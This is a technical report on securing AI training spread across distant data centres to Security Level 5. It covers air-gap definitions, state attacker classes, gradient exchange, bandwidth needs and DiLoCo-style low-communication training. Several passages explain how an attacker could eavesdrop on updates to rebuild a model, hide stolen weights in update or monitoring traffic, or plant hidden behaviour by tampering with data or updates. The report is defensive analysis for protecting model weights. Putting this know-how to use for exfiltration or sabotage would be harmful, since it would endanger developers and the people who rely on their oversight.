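# Air-gapping and long-distance links for multi-site AI training: can they meet Security Level 5?

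## What an air gap is, how training uses several sites, and what Security Level 5 demands

Developers train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, in data centres full of specialised chips. A single training run can last for months, and companies increasingly spread one run over several data centres, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart. The sites must exchange data throughout the run. An air gap is an older idea from computer security. Operators leave a sensitive network unconnected to any other, so data gets in or out only when a person carries it.

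Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection against the strongest state attackers, and the people drafting a standard for it do not yet know whether a training run spread over distant sites can achieve it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections can withstand such attackers even behind several encryption devices in a row. If the connections cannot, large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could severely constrain distributed training or rule it out.

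### What the sites exchange

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and whoever copies them can run the model. The American research organisation RAND introduced the security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It concentrated on weights because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

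Training sets a model's weights by correcting them repeatedly. In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of data, measure how far off its predictions were, and compute the gradient. The gradient has one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would change as that weight increases. The training software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

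In data-parallel training, each site holds a complete copy of the model and works through a different share of the data. Two sites that started with identical copies would therefore compute different gradients and drift apart. To prevent this they exchange gradients, take the average, and both apply the same correction. In its simplest form the rule for each weight is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (gradient at site A + gradient at site B) / 2

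The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.01, and the two sites compute gradients of 0.3 and 0.1. The average gradient is 0.2, so both sites lower the weight to 0.498. Without the exchange, site A would have lowered it to 0.497 and site B to 0.499, and after thousands of steps the sites would have two different models. Practical systems use more elaborate rules, such as smoothing the gradient over many steps, but the sites still have to exchange either gradients or changes to the weights. Whichever they exchange is called the update.

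This report uses an example run to show the scale. Two sites 1,000 km apart together train a model with 1 trillion weights (also called parameters). Each weight takes up 2 bytes, so a full copy of the model takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The sites complete one training step every 10 seconds, or 8,640 steps a day. An update has a number for every weight, so it is as large as the model unless the engineers compress it.

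Updates are also worth stealing, because an attacker who had one copy of the weights, the training settings and every later update could repeat the sites' calculations and keep the stolen copy current until the end of the run. If one site fails and needs a fresh copy of the model, the other site has to send the weights themselves.

### What counts as an air gap

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems at which "they are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated". Data crosses only by hand, under human control. CNSS took the wording from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which illustrates it with a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. The CNSS glossary applies to government systems that handle classified information. It is also a source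 for the usual US reference for security terms, the *Glossary* of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST warns against treating the entries in its *Glossary* as official definitions.

Even this definition may not exclude radio links, which are arguably not physical connections. In a 2022 discussion at the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates, one participant suggested adding the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied with an expectation that nobody should be able to overcome the separation without physical manipulation. This is a good test because two common uses of the term fail it.

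One broad use of the term "air gap" covers a network that a firewall, a device that passes or blocks traffic according to rules, keeps off the internet. Danielson (2025), in *What is Air Gap Security?* from the security company Huntress, includes networks isolated "physically or logically". IBM's *What is an air gap?* separates physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and concedes that the last two offer less robust security. A network behind a firewall still has a cable connecting it to the outside, and software controls what passes along it, so a mistaken rule or a flaw in the firewall can open a path without anyone touching the equipment.

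The other loose use of "air-gapped" matters more for training. An organisation may run a private network over several sites, encrypt all traffic between them, and call the network air-gapped because it has no connection to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues use the term this way. Their SL5 Network is "air-gapped from external networks" but may span distant facilities joined by encrypted links, with stricter rules for the enclosed zones where systems handle the weights.

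Under the CNSS definition, an air gap lies between two particular systems, so a network can be air-gapped from the internet even if its own parts are connected to each other. But a 1,000 km fibre will usually pass through land, ducts and equipment that the AI company does not control. If the company rents capacity from a telecoms carrier, its encryption device plugs directly into the carrier's equipment, and data flows between them automatically and continuously. By the strict definition, that is a physical connection to an outside system. The link may still be secure enough, but its security depends on the encryption and the devices that perform it, whereas a real air gap would hold even if both were faulty.

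CNSS also uses "air gap" in a looser sense. Its definition of *logical perimeter*, which appears in NIST's glossary, gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where a responsible person reviews output before it leaves a system. The person in the strict definition can likewise inspect the data as well as carry the disks, and can refuse to let it cross. Nobody could review updates this way if one crossed every 10 seconds.

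### Five levels and five kinds of attacker

RAND defined its security levels by the attackers a system should stop. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and paired each with a level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions in full. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

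| Level | Attacker class | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million |
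| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | $1 billion |

An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. The top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Thiergart and colleagues use the OC5 description, almost unchanged, for their main adversary. They expect such an adversary because their main use case is a company close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to acquire or hold back.

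RAND points out that states build their tools and access in advance and use them many times, so one more operation can cost far less than developing the capability did. The $1 billion should therefore not be read as the price of a break-in. In the full definitions, the resources of both OC4 and OC5 attackers include the interception of communication infrastructure. Anyone who designs a long-distance link for SL5 should therefore assume that the attacker is already recording everything on the fibre, even if the route is secret or hard to reach.

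To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 routes by which an attacker might reach the weights. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, and RAND generally introduced a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route. The list includes both "eavesdropping and wiretaps" and "digital access to air-gapped networks", so disconnecting a network does not remove every route to the weights.

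RAND's SL5 benchmark includes every measure from the lower levels, eight independent layers of security, and storage of the weights on a completely isolated network (with an exception for models in production use). Rules on data transfer should be strict enough that even people with approved access cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. This is hard to reconcile with the example run, in which 2 TB may have to leave the room every 10 seconds for the training to work.

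RAND describes its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the experts agreed least about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this doubt. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those in its class. To qualify for SL5, a multi-site design therefore needs a case that informed people find plausible, rather than proof that it is unbreakable, and they must judge that case without having seen the attacker's best methods.

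### Theft, tampering and interruption

RAND's 2024 report deals only with theft, while Thiergart and colleagues set confidentiality, integrity and availability as their aims, the traditional three in computer security. A link between training sites can fail on any one of these without failing on the others.

Confidentiality means that an attacker with access to the link learns nothing useful about the weights. The size of the weights normally helps protect them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, explains that nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and that moving them out of a data centre unnoticed is difficult. Multi-site training weakens this defence, because an attacker could hide stolen weights among the model-sized transfers that the link routinely carries.

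Integrity means that nobody can alter the model through the link. Both sites automatically fold each update into their copies, so a forged or modified update would end up in both. Encryption alone does not prevent this, since some ciphers let an attacker change the hidden content without reading it. The receiving device also needs a cryptographic check that the data is genuine and unaltered. An attacker might want to plant a hidden behaviour or make the model a little worse. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the task force behind the draft, argued that sabotage becomes more attractive as rival countries draw level, because a state with good models of its own has less to gain from theft and more from slowing a competitor down. Thiergart was particularly worried about covert sabotage with gradual effects. Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, adds in *A Sprint Toward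 Security Level 5* that a company has weak commercial reasons to guard against some of this, because a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does the company no harm in peacetime.

Availability means that the run can continue. If someone cuts the fibre in the example run, both sites finish their current step and then wait for an update that does not arrive. Each site loses six steps for every minute it waits, and encryption devices cannot prevent this. A spare route helps, and so does a longer synchronisation interval (the time between exchanges).

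These aims can conflict. The SL5 benchmark prioritizes security over availability so strongly that it bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A company that applied the same rule to its training link would shut it down at the first sign of compromise, and an attacker who only wanted to cause delay could exploit this.

### Where AI companies stand

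In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Companies do not publish their level, so estimates since then come from people who work with them. In May 2025 Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also thought that practice was probably uneven across the industry, and doubted that market incentives alone would lead companies to protect themselves against the most capable states. According to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. Nevo was writing about facilities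 in general, without considering links between them.

The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore starts with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. This includes the locations of a company's data centres and the links between them.

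## Large training runs across several data centres: what crosses the link

Companies choose where to build AI data centres largely by where they can get electricity. Yawei Yin, a network engineer at Microsoft, said in a talk reported by Converge Digest that traditional cloud facilities typically draw 50 to 300 megawatts, while AI clusters are heading for 1 to 5 gigawatts. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some parts of the United States have far more spare energy than others, and regulators can be slow to approve new supply, so a company may not be able to get several gigawatts in one place.

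Data is far easier to move than electricity, so Google builds near sources of power and joins the campuses with fibre (Koley and Singh, 2026, *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*). Smaller operators also face limits at a single site. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reported in October on a commercial system that joins two data centres 83 km apart over 12 strands of rented fibre, and cited shortages of power, land and permits as the reason for such systems. Some companies also hold training data that they are not legally allowed to move. A security rule that confined training to one site would therefore limit a run to the power, land and data available there.

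### Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA

Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres to train one model together. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Its partner is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A dedicated fibre network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN (wide-area network), connects the two sites. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some bought years earlier for other uses.

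Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 keynote that the AI WAN can carry up to 400 terabits per second (Tbit/s), according to the reference page *Multicluster training*. That seems to be a total for the whole network, so the Atlanta–Wisconsin route may have much less. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Guthrie described a faster network between neighbouring Fairwater buildings, at one petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. Microsoft's announcements from November 2025 give no efficiency figure for a run over both campuses, and they probably described plans as much as practice. The first Mount Pleasant data centre was not complete until around June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

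Google has trained models across data centres since at least 2023, when it trained Gemini Ultra at several sites on groups of 4,096 of its own chips, called TPUs. *Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023) reported a goodput of 97%, meaning that the chips spent 97% of the elapsed time computing useful new steps. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) described a larger run, on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres, in which the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, although *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents them as similar. The 93.4% includes time spent on repeated steps, which were about 4.5% of the total, so the later run's goodput by the 2023 definition was nearer 89%.

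Google blames the lost time on hardware failures rather than distance, but it has not published the distances. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, declined to tell the trade outlet DCD how many locations the company had used for Gemini Ultra. The "multiple data centres" used for Gemini 2.5 could be buildings on one campus.

The clearest evidence on distance comes from NVIDIA, which trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 both in one data centre and across two, and published the comparison alongside the February 2025 version of its NeMo training software. The baseline used 3,072 GPUs (the chips most companies train on) in one Chicago data centre. The second setup split the GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, and ran at over 96% of the baseline speed. This is good evidence that 1,000 km need not slow training much, although the test was small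 next to Fairwater, where Microsoft plans for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA also didn't publish the link's capacity, so the bandwidth used can't be determined from the result.

### One synchronous step

In synchronous training, all the chips finish a step together before any of them starts the next. A model with a trillion weights does not fit on one chip, so a group of chips holds each copy, and each site has many groups. With the method that NVIDIA used, called hierarchical all-reduce, a step in the example run would go like this:

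1. Each group runs its copy of the model on its own share of the data and computes a gradient.
2. The groups within a site add up their gradients. They divide the work, so that each chip ends up with the site's total for one slice of the weights.
3. Each chip sends its slice to a counterpart at the other site, receives the counterpart's slice, and combines the two.
4. The chips within each site share the combined slices until every group has the complete average. Every group then applies the same correction to its weights.

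Only the third stage uses the long-distance link. Summing the gradients within each site first reduces the traffic. If a site had 100 groups and sent each group's gradients separately, 200 TB would cross the link in each direction at every step. Their sum is only as large as one group's gradients, so 2 TB crosses instead.

The chips within a group use model parallelism, in which each chip holds only part of the model and must exchange intermediate results with the others many times during a step. Google kept model parallelism inside its groups of 4,096 chips. Between groups it used data parallelism, which requires only the exchange of gradients described above.

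### Bandwidth and delay

The 2 TB update is 16 terabits, so the link must carry 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction to exchange updates in 10 seconds. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) gives a consistent estimate, that exchanging a trillion one-byte parameters every second would take on the order of 10 Tbit/s. The exact figure is 8 Tbit/s, five times the example run's rate, because the updates are half as large and ten times as frequent.

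A link of exactly 1.6 Tbit/s would be enough only if the chips kept computing while the data moved. The table shows the result if they stop and wait instead, assuming each step takes 10 seconds of computing.

| Link speed in each direction | Time to send 2 TB | Share of time the chips compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 s | 6% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 s | 20% |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 s | 50% |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 5 s | 67% |
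| 16 Tbit/s | 1 s | 91% |

NVIDIA avoided most of the waiting by splitting the exchange into chunks and sending each chunk while the chips worked on something else. Google's software schedules its exchanges similarly. This works because the chips compute gradients layer by layer, starting from the model's output, so the first gradients are ready well before the last. But the chips have no gradients to send until they have run the model forward on the data. If that takes the first third of the step, under 7 seconds remain for the exchange, and the link needs about 2.4 Tbit/s.

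A large company can buy this much capacity. Koley and Singh describe connections that Google sells to cloud customers in units of 3.2 Tbit/s, and one unit would be enough for the example run. More sites need more capacity. Shah and Blier point out that if each site sends its update separately to every other site, it must send one copy for each of them. With four sites, each would send three copies, and the example run would need 4.8 Tbit/s out of each site. They propose that the network copy the updates on the way out and add them together on the way in. This would save bandwidth, but a device that adds updates together normally has to read them, so an operator could not keep them encrypted all the way between sites.

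The effect of delay depends on how often the sites must wait for each other. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in fibre, so a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km and 10 milliseconds for the round trip. NVIDIA measured 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, presumably because cables do not run straight and the equipment between the sites adds delay. If the sites exchange data once per step, an extra 10 milliseconds lengthens a 10-second step by only 0.1%. If engineers instead split the model's layers across the sites, and the chips had to wait for the other site 400 times per step, the 5-millisecond trips would add 2 seconds. Engineers therefore keep this kind of model parallelism inside a single site.

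The example run can therefore tolerate extra delay far more easily than lost bandwidth. A chain of encryption devices that added a millisecond of delay would lengthen each step by 0.01%, but one that could handle only half the data rate would roughly double the time between steps.

Irregular delays and outages do more damage, because every chip waits for the slowest transfer. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes synchronous training as a "failure amplifier". Within a site, OpenAI addresses this by spreading each transfer over hundreds of paths, but there may be only a few cables between distant sites. In the talk covered by Converge Digest, Yin showed fibres damaged by bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides, and argued that these failures are inevitable. Such damage also gives a saboteur some cover, because an operator who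 loses a cable has good reason to suspect an accident first.

### What else crosses the link

Updates make up most of the traffic, but a run also depends on other data, and an attacker could use any kind to get into a site or get data out.

- Checkpoints are saved copies of the run from which training can resume after a failure. They contain the weights, so an attacker who steals one has the whole model as it stood at that moment. Slides by Microsoft's Bansal (2025) show GPU clusters reaching storage over the company's wide-area network to load models and save checkpoints. For Gemini Ultra, Google kept spare copies in memory and recovered from an intact one. If the intact copy is at the other site, though, the weights still have to cross the link.
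- Training data comes in by the petabyte. Koley and Singh calculate that one petabyte takes 22.2 hours at 100 Gbit/s and 0.7 hours at 3.2 Tbit/s. An attacker who can alter the data may be able to teach the model a hidden behaviour, and a malformed file can exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.
- Code includes the training program, the libraries it uses and the software that drives the chips. It runs next to the weights, so an attacker who slips a malicious change into an update needs no further break-in.
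- Job control tells the chips what to do and when. For Gemini 2.5, Google coordinated every chip from a single Python program, which could also run Python code remotely on the machines at each site. Anyone who took over that program or forged its commands could run code at all the sites at once.
- Monitoring data flows out constantly, so that staff can see errors, slow machines and the progress of training. It is tiny compared with the updates, but malware could hide weights in it. At 1 megabit per second, 2 TB would leave in about six months. At 100 megabits per second it would take less than two days.
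- Repair access lets engineers and suppliers log in from elsewhere to fix faults. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, and although software handled most of them, some repairs need a person. A stolen login gives an attacker the same view of the system, and the same power to change it.

These connections often lead to a general-purpose cloud. Microsoft connects its distributed GPU clusters to the ordinary services in its Azure regions, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes Fairwater as linked to older supercomputers and to the rest of Azure's data centres. Those links are private, but they join the training sites to systems that serve many customers. A company that wanted to isolate two sites would have to cut these connections or build its own replacements, even if the fibre between the sites was perfectly secure. Staff could inspect code and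 training data and carry them in on disks, because both can tolerate a delay of hours or days, but job control has to keep pace with the run.

A thief could also hide stolen weights among the updates. The example run sends about 17 petabytes a day in each direction, so spreading one copy of the weights over a day would add only about 0.01% to the outgoing traffic. Counting bytes is unlikely to reveal the theft, so defenders would need to check that everything leaving the site is an update.

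### What an eavesdropper gains from updates

Without encryption, a tap on the link would pick up the model itself, or something close to it. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* advises customers that the machines in a training job usually send each other information about the model, such as weights, rather than the training data. How much an eavesdropper can make of this depends on what else they have. With the simple training rule from the previous section, the result of a run is:

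final weight = starting weight − learning rate × (sum of the average gradients from every step)

The weight that started at 0.5 fell to 0.498 after an average gradient of 0.2, with a learning rate of 0.01. If the next two average gradients are 0.1 and −0.4, the weight goes to 0.497 and then to 0.501. An eavesdropper who knows the starting value and all three gradients can do the same arithmetic and get 0.501. One who caught only the last gradient learns that the weight rose by 0.004, but not where it began or ended. Repeated for a trillion weights, the first eavesdropper would have the finished model, while the second would have some information about its size and how training was going, but little that anyone could run.

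The eavesdropper must tap both directions to get the exact result, since each site sends only its own half of the average. An eavesdropper who missed only the second gradient would end up at 0.502 instead of 0.501. That error would not grow over later steps, because the sites compute the later gradients from the true weights rather than from the stolen copy. With thousands of steps, a tap that failed for a few minutes would still give a very close copy.

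The starting point may be the easier part for an attacker to get. Training from scratch begins with random numbers generated from a short seed, so an attacker who stole the code and the seed could regenerate them. Other runs begin from a model the developer has already released, or from an earlier checkpoint that someone may already have stolen. An attacker who obtains a checkpoint from late in the run needs only the updates after it.

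Some designs would give an eavesdropper much more. In the network that Shah and Blier propose, the sites exchange the weights themselves, so an attacker who captured one complete exchange would have a usable model without needing a starting point. NVIDIA chose its design for efficiency, but it is also safer because each site keeps its own full set of the data needed to turn gradients into corrections, so only gradients have to cross the link. If the two sites had split that data between them to save memory, each would have had to send the other updated weights at every step.

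An eavesdropper who can read the traffic as it passes needs little storage, because they can apply each update to a running copy of the model and then discard the update. An eavesdropper who cannot yet break the encryption, but hopes to obtain the keys later, has to store all the traffic. For the example run, that is about 35 petabytes a day in both directions, or 3.5 exabytes over 100 days, which would fill more than 100,000 hard disks of 30 TB each. A state could probably store that much for an important enough target, and it would have far less to store if the training method synchronised rarely.

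## Training methods that communicate rarely: the DiLoCo experiments

The example run needs a link of at least 1.6 Tbit/s because its two sites exchange 2 TB at every step. A far slower link would do if each site trained alone for many steps and then sent only the accumulated change. In *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind showed that this can work for small language models. They adapted the method from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

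A slower link is attractive for SL5 because it needs less powerful encryption devices and gives malware less capacity to carry weights out. Whether a company would accept a slower link depends largely on how much it worsens the resulting model.

### The algorithm

Training proceeds in rounds of H steps each, so H is the synchronisation interval. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same shared weights.
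2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training rule.
3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved: change = shared weight at the start − the site's weight after H steps.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them: average change = sum of the changes at all M sites / M.
5. A second training rule, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the old shared weights. All the sites start the next round from the result.

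The simplest outer optimiser just subtracts the average change. Suppose a weight starts the round at 0.5, and after H steps it is 0.46 at site A and still 0.5 at site B. The changes are 0.04 and 0, their average is 0.02, and the new shared weight is 0.48, halfway between the two sites. Douillard and colleagues found that this plain averaging performed poorly. They got the best results from Nesterov momentum, which also takes account of earlier rounds:

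momentum = μ × previous momentum + average change

new shared weight = old shared weight − η × (average change + μ × momentum)

Here η is the outer learning rate and μ sets how much of the previous momentum to keep. With the typical values η = 0.4 and μ = 0.9, the first round lowers the weight by only 0.0152. If the average change stays at 0.02, the momentum builds up to 0.2 and each round then lowers the weight by 0.08, four times the average change. The outer optimiser therefore takes small steps at first and larger ones in directions on which the sites keep agreeing.

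In the main 2023 experiment, eight sites trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500. The model had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, and the sites trained it for 64,000 more. It reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts new text) of 15.02, against 15.30 for an ordinary run that used the same amount of data and computing but exchanged gradients at every step. A third run used the same amount of computing for eight times as many smaller steps and reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long.

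### A link for the example run

With H = 100, the sites in the example run would synchronise every 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). The update is still 2 TB, but the average rate falls from 1.6 Tbit/s to 16 Gbit/s in each direction. If the sites send each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 16-bit one, the update shrinks to 0.5 TB and the rate to 4 Gbit/s.

These figures are averages, and the original method sends its data in bursts. The sites stop training while an entire update crosses, so on a 16 Gbit/s link they would train for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 1,000 seconds. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the waiting. It divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised them at different times. Each fragment is still synchronised every H steps, but the traffic is spread out. The sites also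 keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it in when it arrives. They compress each change to 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size.

In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100, this combination needed 1.1 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 90% of the time. Ordinary training needed 391 Gbit/s.

The method also tolerates long delays. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, loss (the prediction error on new text) rose by less than 0.2% when fragments arrived up to ten steps late. The researchers advise a limit of five steps, which would be 50 seconds in the example run. This tolerance seems to depend on sending updates in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when whole updates were delayed by five steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with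 another. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a way to let updates arrive a full round late, but loss rose from 2.67 to 2.71.

Rare synchronisation makes a stolen copy of the weights much easier to notice as it leaves a site, but it also makes encrypted traffic easier to record and decrypt later. At 4 Gbit/s, the example run sends 43 TB a day in each direction instead of 17 petabytes. A copy of the weights sent out over a day would add almost 5% to the outgoing traffic, rather than 0.01%. But an eavesdropper could record 100 days of traffic on about 290 disks of 30 TB, rather than more than 100,000. Compression does not make the recording less useful, because the sites must all apply identical compressed changes to keep their copies in step, and an eavesdropper with the keys and the starting weights could apply them too.

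### How quality changes with the interval

The broadest study of the method, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), tested H at 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Loss was highest at H = 1 and lowest at H = 5, then rose slowly as H increased further. The rise was slower for larger models. Very short rounds produce small, noisy changes that guide the outer optimiser poorly. With very long rounds, the sites drift too far apart for the average of their changes to work well.

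The 2023 experiments tested H further, up to 2,000, on the 150-million-parameter model. Synchronising more often than every 500 steps brought little benefit. At H = 1,000, perplexity was 2.9% higher than at H = 50, which corresponds to roughly 1% higher loss. With the streaming version and two sites, H = 100 raised loss by 1.4% at 35 million parameters and by 0.4% at 4 billion (from 2.25 to 2.26).

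A 1% increase in loss matters more than it may sound. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary runs was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. On that trend, making a model about 10% smaller and training it with about 19% less computing would raise its loss by 1%. For a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.4% increase in loss would be a significant drawback of using a slower link, though perhaps an acceptable one if the alternative were no second site.

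The number of sites also matters. With H = 30 and eight sites, loss was 3.9% above that of an ordinary run at 35 million parameters and 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion. With two sites, loss was 0.7% above at the smaller size and 0.1% below at the larger. At 10 billion parameters, the two-site run reached a loss of 2.086, against 2.090 for ordinary training. Charles and colleagues also reached 2.086 when they trained a model at one site with the outer optimiser added. The improvement therefore seems to come from the outer optimiser, and splitting the run across two sites did not measurably increase the loss.

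Other results are less encouraging. With four sites, the penalty grew from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion, so it may not keep shrinking as models grow. The researchers predicted the settings for these two sizes from smaller models instead of tuning them, which might explain the increase. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a much larger gap of 2.9%, with a loss of 2.802 for DiLoCo against 2.723 for training that synchronised at every step. Its own method, which adjusts the interval between synchronisations during the run, cut their number from 100 to 73 and narrowed the gap to 2.2%. DiLoCo's performance evidently depends on the set-up, so a company would have to test it on its own models before relying on it.

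### The largest runs

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) addresses another weakness of the earlier versions, in which one slow or broken site holds up all the others. In the new design, the sites never wait. A separate program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, merges them and sends back the result. The team trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight groups of chips and H = 24. At 9 billion parameters, the new design averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2.

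The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives the capacity between regions as 2 to 5 Gbit/s, about what the example run would need with 4-bit updates. This run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The team concedes that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because nobody would attempt a large ordinary run without first arranging more bandwidth. Still, the run shows that the method works over real distances and not only in simulations.

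This design would help the example run survive a cut cable, since both sites could keep training alone for a while. But it can put more sensitive data on the link, because the sites send the syncer their actual weights, one fragment at a time. With H = 24, they send the whole model in 24 steps. If the syncer were at one site, an eavesdropper who could read the other site's traffic would have a usable model within four minutes. Engineers could avoid this by keeping part of the syncer at each site, so that only changes cross between them. A site that has been down for too long would still need the weights and the optimiser's data, which together are three times the size of the model.

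Volunteers and small companies have trained larger models over the internet because they only have slow connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such run in *Covenant-72B*. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They synchronised every 30 steps, spending 20 minutes on training and about 70 seconds on communication in each round.

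To make this possible they compressed the updates far more than Google had. The method, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That works out at 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending every change as a 32-bit number. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team had found that 4-bit updates raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, while 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo gets away with more because each site remembers what it left out and adds most of it to the next update:

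sent = compress(0.95 × leftover + change)

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + change − sent

A small change that repeats in the same direction therefore accumulates until it is large enough to send. If the method worked as well at a trillion parameters, each update in the example run would be about 27 GB, and with H = 30 the link would need to carry only 0.7 Gbit/s.

It is hard to tell how much this reduced the model's quality, because nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in one place on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which covers SparseLoCo, also gives results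 for the 72-billion-parameter run and for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with 10 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7% on MMLU, but it is much smaller, so its score is a poor test of the training method. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbit/s network.

The Covenant run was open to anyone, so its organisers also had to guard against sabotage. Their software measured the loss on small samples of data before and after applying a participant's update, and scaled down unusually large updates. A company could run the same checks between its own sites, since it would have 17 minutes between updates instead of 10 seconds. The checks would catch crude tampering, but probably not a hidden behaviour that leaves the model's ordinary predictions unchanged.

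The table gives the largest H tested at each scale. "Matched run" means ordinary training of the same model for comparison.

| Parameters | Sites or groups | Largest H | Compression | Against a matched run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 2,000 | none | perplexity 1.8% lower at H = 500 | Douillard and colleagues, 2023 |
| up to 2.4 billion | varied | 300 | none | loss 0.1% lower at H = 30 with 2 sites and 2.4 billion parameters | Charles and colleagues |
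| 4 billion | 2 | 100 | 4-bit | loss 0.4% higher | Douillard and colleagues, 2025 |
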